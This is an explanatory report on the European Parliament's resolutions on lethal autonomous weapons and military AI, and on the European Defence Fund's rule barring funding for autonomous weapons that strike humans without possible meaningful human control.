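# The European Parliament's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, and the European Defence Fund

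## What did the European Parliament ask for in 2018?

The European Parliament is the directly elected assembly of the European Union (EU). On 12 September 2018, its members voted for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are weapons that select and attack targets without effective human control. Campaigners and newspapers usually call them killer robots. The Parliament addressed them again in January 2021, in a wider resolution on military and other state uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Between the two votes, it helped write the European Defence Fund regulation, which bars EU funding for certain autonomous weapons.

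### Resolutions, laws and the defence fund

A resolution states the Parliament's political position. It binds no one and requires very little of the ministers who receive it. In the Council of the EU's *Entschließungen und Beschlüsse des Europäischen Parlaments* (2018), a note on the Parliament's September session, the Council's secretariat counted 39 acts, 14 legislative and 25 non-legislative, and asked the governments to take note of them. The resolution on autonomous weapons was one of the non-legislative acts.

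A law takes longer to pass than a resolution and has more effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend it and must agree on the same wording, so the Parliament can hold out for a clause it wants. In foreign policy, the member states settle the EU's position among themselves, normally by unanimity, and the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, presents it abroad. Members of the Parliament can do little more than ask questions and make recommendations. The Parliament could therefore only make requests about a weapons treaty, but a law on EU defence funding needed its approval.

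The European Defence Fund pays for defence research and the development of military equipment, in projects that bring together companies and institutes from several countries. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 under Regulation (EU) 2021/697, as amended, is €9.453 billion, with €3.151 billion for research and €6.302 billion for development. The fund was still a proposal when the Parliament voted in September 2018.

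### Which weapons count as LAWS

An armed drone has no pilot on board, but a person far away still decides when it fires. In an autonomous weapon the on-board computers take that decision, which is the contrast at the start of the University of Pretoria's *UP law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018). (Christof Heyns, a law professor there and a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, had done some of the research that the Parliament cited.)

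The decision has two parts, selecting a target and attacking it, which specialists call the critical functions of a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose definition the Italian institute IAI reproduces, counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as part of selection, and any use of force as part of attack. It considers a weapon autonomous if it does both without human intervention. The United States similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Neither definition covers a machine that only flies or navigates by itself.

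Unlike those two definitions, which describe what a machine can do, the Parliament's is about what people do. Its resolution defines LAWS as weapon systems that select and attack individual targets without "meaningful human control" over those functions. Under this definition, the same missile might count as a LAWS in one army but not in another, depending on how its crews use it. The word "meaningful" suggests that some kinds of control are not enough, such as an operator having two seconds to approve whatever a screen proposes. The Parliament did not say how much control would be enough, and EU law still has no definition.

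One draft, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), written for the main centre-right group, the European People's Party (EPP), defined both autonomy and meaningful control. It would have called a weapon autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to modify its own logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without a human. Control would have been meaningful if the operator could change the task or break off an attack in order to comply with the laws of war. Few commanders would want a weapon designed to disregard its orders, so a ban on those terms would have restricted armies very little.

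The adopted definition covers much more. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the official online summary, gives examples ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom to fight, and when and where. These examples are somewhat hard to reconcile with the resolution's statement that EU forces currently operate no LAWS. Whether a missile that picks out its own target counts as LAWS depends on how much control the person who launches it keeps, which the resolution does not define. The EPP draft makes the same statement about EU forces, but with an exception for weapons that defend platforms, troops and populations against fast threats such as incoming missiles. Even for these weapons, Gahler and colleagues wanted human operators to decide on any attack on an aircraft with people inside.

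### The vote and the earlier calls

Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, lists seven motions for this resolution. Six political groups then agreed on a joint text: the EPP, the centre-left S&D, the liberal ALDE, the Greens/EFA, the left-wing GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. It passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

The initiative came from the Greens, and a comparison of the drafts suggests that they got most of what they wanted. Their draft, *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), asked for an international ban, an EU position by November and limits on defence money. All three are in the joint text in some form. Gahler and colleagues had also asked for an EU position, but not for a ban.

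In February 2014 the Parliament had already called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, in a resolution on armed drones that passed by 534 votes to 49, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). It did so again on 5 July 2018, in its advice to the Council on the coming session of the UN General Assembly. That text also contained the request for a common EU position, and the Campaign's *Parliamentary actions in Europe* gives the vote as 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions. The September vote is the best measure of support because it was the first of the three on autonomous weapons alone. The 2014 and July 2018 texts also covered many other subjects, and a member could vote against either for other reasons, so the figures don't show that support fell and then recovered.

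### The reasons and the demands

The Parliament's first reason was that people are accountable for life-and-death decisions, so they must be central to making them. The official press release, reprinted in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), stated more bluntly that "machines cannot make human-like decisions". The second reason was legal. International humanitarian law requires attackers to protect civilians and take precautions, and the Parliament saw fundamental legal and ethical questions in letting a machine select targets.

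The members also worried that such a weapon might malfunction because of badly written code, or because an enemy state or another group had hacked it. They feared what the resolution called an "unprecedented and uncontrolled" arms race. For this they relied on an open letter of August 2017 in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies had urged governments to prevent an arms race.

Some of these reasons support a ban more strongly than others. Bad code and hacking also threaten remotely operated weapons, and better engineering might reduce both. The argument from accountability, if it is right, applies even to a weapon that works perfectly.

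For these reasons, the Parliament made two main demands of the member states and the High Representative. The first was to develop, before a UN meeting in November 2018, a common EU position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment". The second was to work towards negotiations on a legally binding treaty prohibiting LAWS, which *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) quotes from the adopted text. The Parliament also stressed the importance of preventing the development and production of such weapons. Bütikofer and colleagues had wanted to prevent research as well, but the press release on the adopted text does not mention it.

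The UN meeting was a meeting of the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons under the treaty in Geneva. In August 2018 most of the 88 states taking part agreed that people should keep some form of control over the use of force, but they could not agree on how to secure it and recommended more talks. Conn reports that the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel opposed a ban most strongly. By the Greens' count, 26 governments wanted one.

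The EU's governments disagreed widely, according to a list that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots drew up that month. Austria, with Brazil and Chile, wanted negotiations on a binding treaty. France and Germany proposed a political declaration without legal force, which Germany saw as a step towards new law and France as the final outcome. Ireland thought negotiations premature. Italy wanted to look at the potential benefits of autonomy and thought existing rules could deal with the concerns. The Netherlands opposed a new treaty and held that good programming before deployment was enough control, a view that the Parliament's three words about deployment directly contradict. The list reflects the reading of an impatient campaign group. Daan Kayser of PAX, a peace organisation in the same campaign, thought that most European countries saw the need for "concrete measures". Both accounts can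 be true, since a declaration is also a concrete measure. But the Parliament had given 28 governments about ten weeks to agree, and they were divided on whether to seek a treaty at all.

### The sentence on defence money

One sentence of the resolution concerned EU defence programmes, where the Parliament could do more than make requests. Members recalled their position of 13 March 2018 on the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), a smaller forerunner of the European Defence Fund, and underlined their willingness to take a similar position on the defence research and development programmes then in preparation and on the later fund. The Parliament's online summary misprints the year of the March position as 2013. The EPP and Green drafts both have 2018, and no such programme existed in 2013.

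The March position was a negotiating mandate, the terms on which the Parliament's team went into talks with the Council. Bütikofer and colleagues pointed in particular to its Article 6, which covered what projects could receive money, and counted the mandate among the texts in which the Parliament had pressed for a ban on autonomous weapons. The September sentence follows their draft almost word for word.

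The sentence is weaker than its sponsors made it sound. The day before the vote, the Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) described the initiative as a call to ensure that no money from the fund went into researching or developing killer robots. The members actually adopted a negotiating position, which did not define "similar" and which they could still concede in the talks. Even so, they had told the Council in advance, by a very large majority, what they would ask for.

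### Mogherini's answer and the objections

Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, spoke to the Parliament on 11 September, the day before the vote. According to the Reuters report by Psaledakis (2018), she told members that this might look like a debate about the distant future or science fiction, and that it was not. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, boiled her position down to four points in the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018):

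- International law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to all weapon systems.
- Humans must make the decisions on lethal force, keep control of the weapons they use and remain accountable.
- The UN convention is the right place to discuss and regulate these weapons.
- Policy should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI.

She also intended to raise the subject with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting her Global Tech Panel, which first met that June and included some of the AI experts who had been most outspoken about autonomous weapons.

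The EEAS claimed that the resolution reflected this position, which is about half right. Both include human decision and accountability. None of the four points includes a treaty banning LAWS, although Mogherini's side accepted that regulation should define which aspects of the technology are prohibited. The EEAS also said the EU already had a "clear and strong position", but then the Parliament would have had little reason to request a common one urgently. More likely, the four points were general enough for both Austria and France to accept, and the Parliament wanted a position that would make them choose.

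Most speakers in the debate supported the resolution, Psaledakis reports, but some feared that legislation would hold back AI research for everyday use. Mogherini's fourth point was meant for them, and she added that scientists should be free to work knowing that nobody would use their discoveries to harm innocent people. Support from many researchers also helped the case for the resolution. Besides the 116 founders, the Parliament cited a 2015 letter from more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and a pledge by 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop, produce or use LAWS. This support is decent evidence that many people in the field did not feel threatened by a ban. It is still unclear how a ban could leave civilian work alone, because the same image recognition can be used in a delivery robot and a missile.

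The other worry was that Europe would be less safe if the EU gave up these weapons and its rivals did not. In the EPP's draft, Gahler and colleagues had warned that too many "self-imposed restrictions" could lose Europe its technological edge and give others an advantage on the battlefield. The Parliament's summary of the adopted text contains no such warning. Bodil Valero, the Greens' spokesperson on security, said that autonomous weapons "must be banned internationally". This partly answers the worry, because a treaty would also bind any rivals that joined it, but the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel had argued against a ban in August. Refusing to fund such weapons from the EU budget, as the sentence on defence money proposed, would bind only Europeans, whatever happened in Geneva. Gahler and colleagues had warned against this kind of restriction, but the EPP still put its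 name to the joint text.

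## What did the 2021 report on military AI add, and has the position held?

The European Parliament returned to autonomous weapons on 20 January 2021, in a long resolution on AI and international law. Members repeated the call for a ban and added demands for military AI in general. They also accepted that armies might use lethal autonomous weapons as a last resort, which is hard to reconcile with banning them. The resolution passed by a much smaller majority than the 2018 resolution.

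### Two committees and one text

Gilles Lebreton, a French law professor and member of the far-right National Rally, drafted the text for the Legal Affairs Committee. He sat in the Parliament with Identity and Democracy (ID), a group of nationalist parties. As rapporteur, the member in charge of a text, he also negotiated changes with a counterpart from each of the other groups. The text was an own-initiative report, meaning the Parliament chose the subject itself and had no Commission proposal to amend, and it led to another resolution.

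Lebreton began with military uses. He writes in his explanatory statement to the committee's report (European Parliament, 2021) that colleagues asked in June 2020 for civil uses and private international law to be covered as well. The civil parts eventually covered health care, courts, transport, deepfakes, social scoring and facial recognition.

Because the Foreign Affairs Committee is responsible for weapons policy, it wrote an opinion, with the Estonian liberal Urmas Paet as rapporteur. An opinion is a list of suggested paragraphs that the lead committee can accept or reject. Lebreton's committee accepted most of them. The final paragraphs on the arms race, the UN talks and who decides to attack a target are close to what Paet's committee wrote.

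Legal Affairs left out a suggestion calling on the developers of LAWS to stop all design, prototyping and production. An earlier version, in an amendment that Parltrack reproduces, addressed the call to Russia and the United States by name. Another amendment called on the members of the UN Security Council to class swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. Foreign Affairs kept only a milder request for an effective way to stop LAWS from spreading.

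### AI as an aid to human decisions

In the European Parliament's press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, Lebreton summed up his main rule as being that AI "must always remain a tool used only to assist decision-making" or action. A person must be able to correct, halt or disable a system that behaves unexpectedly or has been hacked. Humans remain responsible for decisions left to a machine, and it must be possible to identify the person responsible.

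The law of armed conflict applies in full to military AI. Members cited a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice to argue that existing rules also cover new weapons. They also invoked the Martens clause, an old principle of that law under which humanity and the public conscience set limits even where no treaty does.

Much of the military part applies three rules of international humanitarian law. Distinction means telling combatants from civilians, proportionality means not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and precaution means taking care before and during an attack. The Parliament wanted AI to make no autonomous decisions involving any of these rules. It also said military AI must be able to distinguish combatants from non-combatants and recognise a surrendering soldier. The two demands are compatible if the machine classifies what it detects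 and a person decides what to do about it.

This division of labour has a well-known weakness. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, imagines a person in a box who presses yes or no whenever a screen suggests an action. The person makes every decision, but people tend to trust machines, and this person has no reason to doubt the suggestions. Kakko considers this human control, but not meaningful human control.

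Members also warned of clear risks when someone decides purely on the basis of data, profiles and recommendations from a machine. They wanted the operator to fully understand the situation, notice when it changes and be able to intervene in an attack or stop it. A crew with only seconds to react could hardly meet that standard. Members also wanted an independent authority to audit high-risk military systems periodically.

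The 2021 text is also more welcoming to military technology than the 2018 one, which focused on the dangers. Members pointed out that robots can clear mines, keep soldiers at a distance and help defend them against swarms of drones. They asked for more investment in European military AI and for common standards with allies. They also encouraged all states to assess how AI-enabled weapons could benefit their security.

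### A ban with a last resort

The 2021 report's paragraphs on autonomous weapons are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 27, members repeated the 2018 definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons without meaningful human control. In paragraph 29, they insisted on an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and a ban on killer robots. But in paragraph 34, they accepted LAWS as a last resort, lawful only under strict human control that lets a person take back command at any time.

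The definition of LAWS covers only weapons without meaningful human control, but in that last sentence the Parliament allowed LAWS on condition that humans strictly control them. No weapon could meet this condition, because a weapon under strict human control would not be a LAWS.

Other paragraphs have the same problem, because they make sense only if states are allowed to own LAWS. Under them, armies should use LAWS only in specific cases, following authorisation procedures that the public, or at least the national parliament, can read. LAWS should comply with the 1980 weapons convention and be added to the list of weapons under the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports. Designers should not give them a human form, "in order to rule out any possibility of confusing humans with robots" (English version quoted by the defence publisher Janes).

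Paet's opinion contains nothing like these paragraphs. Foreign Affairs had treated LAWS as weapons that nobody should build, whereas much of what Legal Affairs added treats them as dangerous weapons that need regulation. The final text contains both views, probably because "LAWS" was used in two senses.

The looser sense is common in the UN talks, where LAWS often means any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, with or without supervision. In its June 2021 paper for those talks, the European Union (2021) wanted armies to deploy LAWS only under an appropriate or sufficient level of human control. Paragraph 34 is coherent if LAWS has this looser sense, because under it such weapons are lawful only while people control them.

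Even then, paragraphs 27 and 34 set different standards. Specialists distinguish between weapons with a human in the loop, who must approve each action, weapons with a human on the loop, who watches and can interrupt, and weapons with a human out of the loop, which can operate without anyone. Paragraph 27 requires a human in the loop, since an operator must always decide to select a target and use lethal force. Paragraph 34 seems to require only a human on the loop.

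An air-defence battery that fires at approaching aircraft unless an officer stops it fails the test in paragraph 27, but it might pass the one in paragraph 34, as a last resort. The absolute ban in paragraph 34 covers only weapons with the human entirely out of the loop. Governments would give up little by accepting that ban, since by Kakko's account no state in the UN talks has publicly endorsed weapons entirely outside human control.

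### Was the text too weak?

The centre-left S&D group voted against the report. In *S&D Group stands firm on Parliament's unambiguous call for ban on killer robots*, it objected that the report crossed "a clear red line" on human control and failed to respect the position of 2018. Marcos Ros Sempere, its negotiator on the text, accused ID and the conservatives of using the report to "muddy the waters". The Brussels defence news site B2 took up the phrase "red line", asking in the headline of *Artificial intelligence* whether the Parliament had crossed it. B2 called the position firm, though still too weak for some.

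Kakko criticises the last-resort clause more precisely. An army can use a weapon as a last resort only if somebody has already developed it, so the clause implicitly permits developing LAWS. Nobody can define in advance which situations would qualify, and governments with no interest in regulation could exploit that. Kakko's example is the "dead hand", a Soviet system, still in use in Russia, for launching nuclear weapons when an attack has left nobody alive to give the order. It is meant only for the most extreme emergency, yet no human controls it. Kakko would close the loophole by requiring meaningful human control in every case.

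The full text resolves half of this. Kakko quotes the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*, which puts the last resort and strict human control in separate sentences and omits the absolute ban. A reader of the summary could easily mistake the last resort for an exception to human control. In paragraph 34 of the full text, the two conditions apply together, and a dead hand would be illegal even in an emergency. Lebreton defended the report in similar terms, saying that AI must never "replace or relieve humans of their responsibility".

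In 2018 the Parliament wanted to prevent the development and production of LAWS, and it recalled that position in paragraphs 27 and 32 of the 2021 report. It can't consistently hold that position and also want armies to keep these weapons in reserve, unless it means different weapons. S&D was therefore right that the 2021 text blurred the earlier position, although the text still includes the ban.

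### Did support for a ban fall?

The 2021 resolution passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Compared with 2018, the share in favour fell from 82.5% to 52.8%, and nearly six times as many members voted against. Parliament's membership had changed with the 2019 election and the departure of the British members, but this can hardly explain such a large drop.

The S&D vote explains much of it. The group had backed the joint text in 2018, and in January 2021 it held about 145 of the 705 seats, so it probably supplied around half of the votes against. Its members wanted a firmer ban. They also wanted an outright moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities, but the resolution only asked the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium and then consider one. Tiemo Wölken, the group's legal affairs spokesperson, said they could not support the report without a clear call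 for a moratorium. The short statement mentions the "far right ID Group" three times, which suggests the report's author mattered as well.

A committee vote six months earlier is better evidence of what members thought about the weapons. On 6 July 2020 the Foreign Affairs Committee adopted Paet's opinion by 60 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The opinion did not mention last resort or facial recognition, and it called on developers to stop work on LAWS. According to the roll call in the committee report, every member from the centre-right EPP, the liberals, the Greens and the conservative ECR group voted for it, as did 14 of the 15 S&D members. Reinhard Bütikofer and Michael Gahler, who had drafted rival motions in 2018, both voted for it. Four of the six ID members abstained.

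All four members of the Left group voted against the opinion. The group was wary of the opinion's calls for more spending on military AI and closer cooperation with NATO, and its members are unlikely to have voted against it because they supported autonomous weapons. Agence Europe's *Report by The Left on impact and threats of artificial intelligence* (2021) records that the group's members on the defence subcommittee published a study in January 2021 of the threats from AI in EU defence programmes.

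Support for a ban therefore seems to have been broad in mid-2020, at least among the 70 members who dealt with foreign policy, but the majority in the full chamber was willing to accept a softer text. Parltrack lists seven paragraphs on which members voted separately, which allowed them to delete a passage without rejecting the whole text. Five of the seven concern autonomous weapons, including paragraph 34, which contains the last-resort provision, and paragraph 37 on permitted uses. All seven stayed in, and they read the same in the committee's French report as in the Bulgarian version of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021). Most members kept the last-resort provision when they could have deleted it, which is better evidence that the position softened than the final vote count.

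### The AI Act, drones and the talks in Geneva

The resolution's first paragraph called for a common European legal framework for AI, explicitly including military uses. Members had noticed that the Commission left these uses out of its 2020 White Paper, the policy paper that preceded its legislation. The Commission left them out again in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It had therefore already rejected the request for common rules on military uses when it formally responded to the resolution on 9 July 2021, the date given in the European Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial intelligence* (2021).

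The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, keeps the exemption and widens it. It does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software sold for both military and civilian use still has to comply in its civilian use. In the preamble, the legislators explain that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Parliament, as one of the legislators, approved the law in 2024 without the European rules on military AI that it had asked for in 2021.

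Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also gave members more urgent reasons to think about military technology. On 22 January 2026 they adopted a resolution on drones and new systems of warfare by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Drones and new systems of warfare*, drones are a defining feature of modern war, and cheap precision strikes have permanently changed the battlefield. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* (2026) describes the resolution's main request as a unified EU approach to developing, deploying and governing drones and defences against them.

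The subject is very different from that of 2018, but wanting more drones doesn't reverse the Parliament's position. Its definition of LAWS never included drones whose pilots choose the targets from the ground, so a member could vote for thousands of them and still want a ban on LAWS. Electronic jamming puts pressure on that position. A drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can finish the attack alone, so an army that buys many drones has a strong reason to buy ones with that capability.

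Since the AI Act leaves weapons to international law, the ban depends on the UN talks. In 2019 the participating states agreed on eleven guiding principles, including a responsible chain of human command. They then made little progress, because the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In its 2021 paper the European Union argued that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines at any stage of a weapon's life. This is part of the common position the Parliament had requested. But the paper also sets conditions for deploying LAWS, in the loose sense of the term, whereas the Parliament had wanted a treaty to prohibit them.

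In 2023 the states in the convention told their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons by the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The group was to do this "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a binding treaty or something weaker. Two of the major military powers had already shown little interest in a treaty. Kakko reports that the United States was among those who held that existing humanitarian law was enough, and that Russia complained that talk of meaningful human control merely politicised the discussion.

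## Which autonomous weapons may the fund not pay for, and who wrote the rule?

The European Defence Fund may not pay to develop autonomous weapons that strike people without any possibility of meaningful human control. The rule is in Article 10(6) of the fund's law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697*. The Parliament got the rule into the law, but in a narrower form than it first proposed, so the fund can still pay for some weapons that the Parliament sought to ban in its 2018 resolution.

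### How the rule got into the law

According to the Greens, the Parliament had pressed for a ban on funding autonomous weapons in its March 2018 mandate on the EDIDP, the fund's forerunner. The final EDIDP rules, Regulation (EU) 2018/1092 of July 2018, seem to have no such ban. In a December 2018 speech, given in Swedish and recorded in the European Parliament's *Einrichtung des Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds (Aussprache)* (2018), Bodil Valero of the Greens complained that the Parliament had repeatedly opposed funding lethal autonomous weapons, that the Council had not agreed, and that anything was therefore possible. She didn't name the EDIDP, but it was the programme on which the Council had finished negotiating.

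Anna Turek, a lawyer writing for the weapons-control group Article 36, calls the fund's regulation the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons (*The European Defence Fund*, 2024). This is indirect evidence that the EDIDP rules had not already barred autonomous weapons.

The Commission proposed the fund itself in June 2018. Its proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles of a law. The recital gave the example of weapons designed to carry out lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions". Their eligibility for funding was to depend on developments in international law. No treaty banned such weapons, so the fund could have paid for them. Any state in the Geneva talks, including one outside the EU, could have kept them eligible by blocking a treaty.

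On 14 September 2018, two days after the Parliament's resolution, the German Social Democrat Constanze Krehl tabled an amendment to this recital in two committees. Parltrack's *150 Amendments of Constanze KREHL related to 2018/0254(COD)* shows that she kept the Commission's sentence and added that such weapons should be excluded from Union funding. The amended text was clumsy because it made the weapons ineligible at once but also left their eligibility to future law.

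Another amendment put a ban in the articles. Its first version, which Turek quotes, covered lethal autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of individual targets. The Commission offered nothing similar, and in the debate on 11 December, Commissioner Elżbieta Bieńkowska promised only that the fund would not support capabilities prohibited by international law.

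The Parliament voted on its negotiating position the next day, and talks with the Council followed. On 18 April 2019 members adopted the agreed text by 328 votes to 231, with 19 abstentions. The summary in the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027* (2019) already contains the exclusion in almost its final wording. The April vote is weak evidence of support for the exclusion, because it was on the whole fund, which the Greens and the Left had attacked as a gift to the arms industry.

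Final adoption came two years later, on 29 April 2021, and all 27 governments voted in favour. The final recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), repeat the exclusion and keep the link to international law, but drop the Commission's example. If a treaty bans more kinds of autonomous weapon, the fund will have to stop supporting those too, because the first paragraph of Article 10(6) bars funding for anything that applicable international law prohibits.

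### What the dates say about influence

The September 2018 resolution could have influenced the exclusion, because it came after the Commission's proposal and before the Parliament's negotiating position. But on defence funding it restated the position of March 2018. The January 2021 resolution cannot have shaped the exclusion, because it came 21 months after the negotiators had settled the wording. The 2019 text may instead have influenced the 2021 resolution. In that resolution, the Parliament accepted LAWS as a last resort if a person could take back command at any time, which is close to the "possibility" of control in the 2019 text, though the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone copied it.

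The Commission's articles had no rule on autonomous weapons. The Parliament's amendment introduced one, and a narrower version became law. The amendment matches the September resolution's definition of LAWS almost word for word, so the two texts probably had a common origin. It is unclear whether the resolution made a difference. Members who had wanted a ban in March would probably have proposed one anyway. The resolution's large majority may have convinced the Council that the Parliament would hold out, but that is a guess.

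It is also unclear who narrowed the rule. In *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (2024), Federico Santopinto, a researcher at the French institute IRIS, credits the Parliament with imposing the term "meaningful" human control on governments that preferred "sufficient". His evidence for the governments' preference is a statement by the High Representative in September 2020. The rule's wording was more than a year old by then, so the statement is weak evidence of what happened in the talks.

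The other changes probably came from the Council, since they appeared between the Parliament's first version and the text agreed with the governments. But the Parliament itself had set a precedent for the exception for defensive systems. As Santopinto points out, point 6 of the 2018 resolution had already left autonomous anti-air systems out of the definition of LAWS, much as the EPP had wanted.

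### The wording, phrase by phrase

This is a reading of the text, not an official interpretation. None of the regulation's 24 definitions covers lethal autonomous weapons, meaningful human control or countermeasures. The regulation does define "control", but as decisive influence over a company.

The final rule applies to weapons "without the possibility for" meaningful human control, while the Parliament's first version depended on whether people actually controlled the weapon. For example, a weapon might have one setting in which an operator approves each target and another in which the machine chooses alone. The fund could apparently pay for it because the first setting offers the possibility of control, but under the 2018 definition it would be a LAWS whenever a crew used the second setting.

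A practical reason for the change is that the weapon does not exist yet when a company applies for money, so officials can judge only its design, not how a crew uses it. They could still have insisted on a design without the second setting.

The later version refers to "selection and engagement decisions" where the first referred to "critical functions". Engagement is the military word for attack, so the substance hardly changed. Dropping "individual targets" might widen the rule slightly, to weapons that attack groups or areas. The "and" is ambiguous in both versions. Suppose an operator picks the target and the machine alone decides whether to fire. The weapon is ineligible if people must be able to control both decisions, but eligible if the rule excludes only weapons for which they can control neither.

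Santopinto objects to the word "control". The law requires only control, so a manufacturer can use EU money to build a machine that chooses to kill, as long as it also provides for a supervisor, who may simply watch. Requiring a human decision before each attack would prevent this. Santopinto is right about the technology, although "meaningful" must rule out some supervisors or it would add nothing. The word "possibility" looks like the bigger loophole, since it means the supervisor need not even be there.

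The words "when carrying out strikes against humans" narrow the rule most. They were in neither the first version nor the 2018 definition. A weapon that finds and destroys radars, empty vehicles or other drones is outside the rule, however little control anyone has over it. Turek connects the phrase with calls from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots and several states to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which use sensors to search for targets that fit the profile of a person. The Parliament had also wanted to ban weapons that search for other kinds of targets.

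Finally, the fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". Early warning systems only detect things, so they hardly need an exception, but countermeasures could include guns and missiles. Santopinto thinks the legislators probably had air defence in mind, and doubts that anyone can confine the exception to it. An air-defence battery can shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and Russia has reportedly fired S-300 air-defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine.

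The exclusion covers the development of "weapons", whereas the paragraph before it, on things that international law prohibits, covers "products and technologies". The fund can support single components, including intangible ones such as software, so a project that developed target-recognition software but no weapon might fall outside the exclusion.

A company might also argue, though weakly, that "development" leaves out research, which has its own budget in the fund. Article 10 is in the part of the regulation that applies to both research and development, and if the word left out research, the article's first paragraph, which also uses it, would allow research on banned weapons.

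### Four test cases

The table compares how four weapons would probably fare under the Parliament's first version and under the law.

| Weapon | Parliament's first version | Article 10(6) as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts people, with no override | No funding | No funding |
| The same munition with an operator's veto | Depends on the control people actually have | Eligible if the veto makes meaningful control possible |
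| Automatic anti-drone gun | No funding, read literally | Eligible |
| Autonomous anti-tank weapon fired at a crewed tank | No funding | Unclear, probably eligible |

The rule was made to exclude weapons like the munition without an override. A company could try to present that munition as a defensive countermeasure, for example because it guards a base. If that worked, the rule would exclude little.

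A weapon is much harder to classify if a human can veto its attack. In Santopinto's view, a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, is clearly a LAWS if it then attacks by itself, but the answer is less clear if it needs some human control first. Much would depend on how much time and information the operator has, and the regulation sets no minimum for either. The applicant would have to show that meaningful control is possible, but not that any army would exercise it.

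The anti-drone gun is eligible on two separate grounds: its target is a machine, and it is a countermeasure. The first version of the rule was not limited to strikes on people and did not exempt countermeasures, although a lawyer could have cited the resolution's exception for anti-air systems. If the gun could also select and shoot people on the ground without an operator being able to intervene, it would fall under the first row and be ineligible.

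The anti-tank weapon is the most difficult case because it targets a vehicle but kills the crew. The phrase "against humans" more likely limits the rule to weapons that target people. It would also be natural to apply the phrase to any strike that kills people, but then it would add almost nothing, since the rule already covers only "lethal" weapons. On the more likely reading, the fund could pay for a weapon that attacks a tank and kills its crew without a human decision, but not for one that attacks a soldier standing next to the tank in the same way.

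This distinction has some merit, because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and is rarely driven by civilians. But the Parliament's accountability argument applies equally to both weapons.

### A precedent, or a condition on EU money?

Turek argues that the rule should influence the UN talks. In those talks, some EU governments oppose the phrase "meaningful human control", and some consider special rules for weapons that target people unnecessary or unworkable. Yet all 27 governments voted for a regulation that contains both the phrase and such rules. The regulation also resembles the "two-tier" treaty that many campaigners want, which would ban some weapons and set conditions for the rest. The fund cannot pay for one group of weapons, and every other project must comply with the law and with ethical principles.

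The strongest argument here is that a government that has voted for meaningful human control as a legal test can't easily say the test is too vague for any law. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments were voting on a fund worth billions of euros and could have accepted one sentence they disliked to get it.

Turek also infers that EU lawmakers found existing international law insufficient, since they added a separate rule on autonomous weapons to the general one on prohibited weapons. This goes too far, because the EU can refuse to pay for something lawful without thinking it should be unlawful.

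The paper acknowledges that the rule covers only the EU budget, so a member state can develop the same weapon with its own money. Santopinto makes the same point more sharply and concludes that the fund could in theory finance autonomous lethal technology, but found no information that it had done so by April 2024. Under the regulation, companies also keep the results they produce in most projects. A company could therefore develop a controllable weapon with EU money and later remove the operator with national money, and Article 10(6) would not prevent this.

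The rule can help in Geneva only if diplomats know how officials apply it. Turek therefore recommends inviting the fund's officials to the international talks to explain how they test for meaningful human control. That would be useful, and the officials would presumably have to decide how the rule applies to cases like the veto and the tank.

### Do newer programmes repeat it?

The fund runs only until the end of 2027, and other EU defence programmes need their own rules. In April 2024 Santopinto expected that the planned European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) would very probably not pay for LAWS. That forecast doesn't establish what the final EDIP law says. Santopinto took the same view of two earlier programmes, for joint weapons purchases and ammunition production, though he found that neither was legally barred from funding LAWS.

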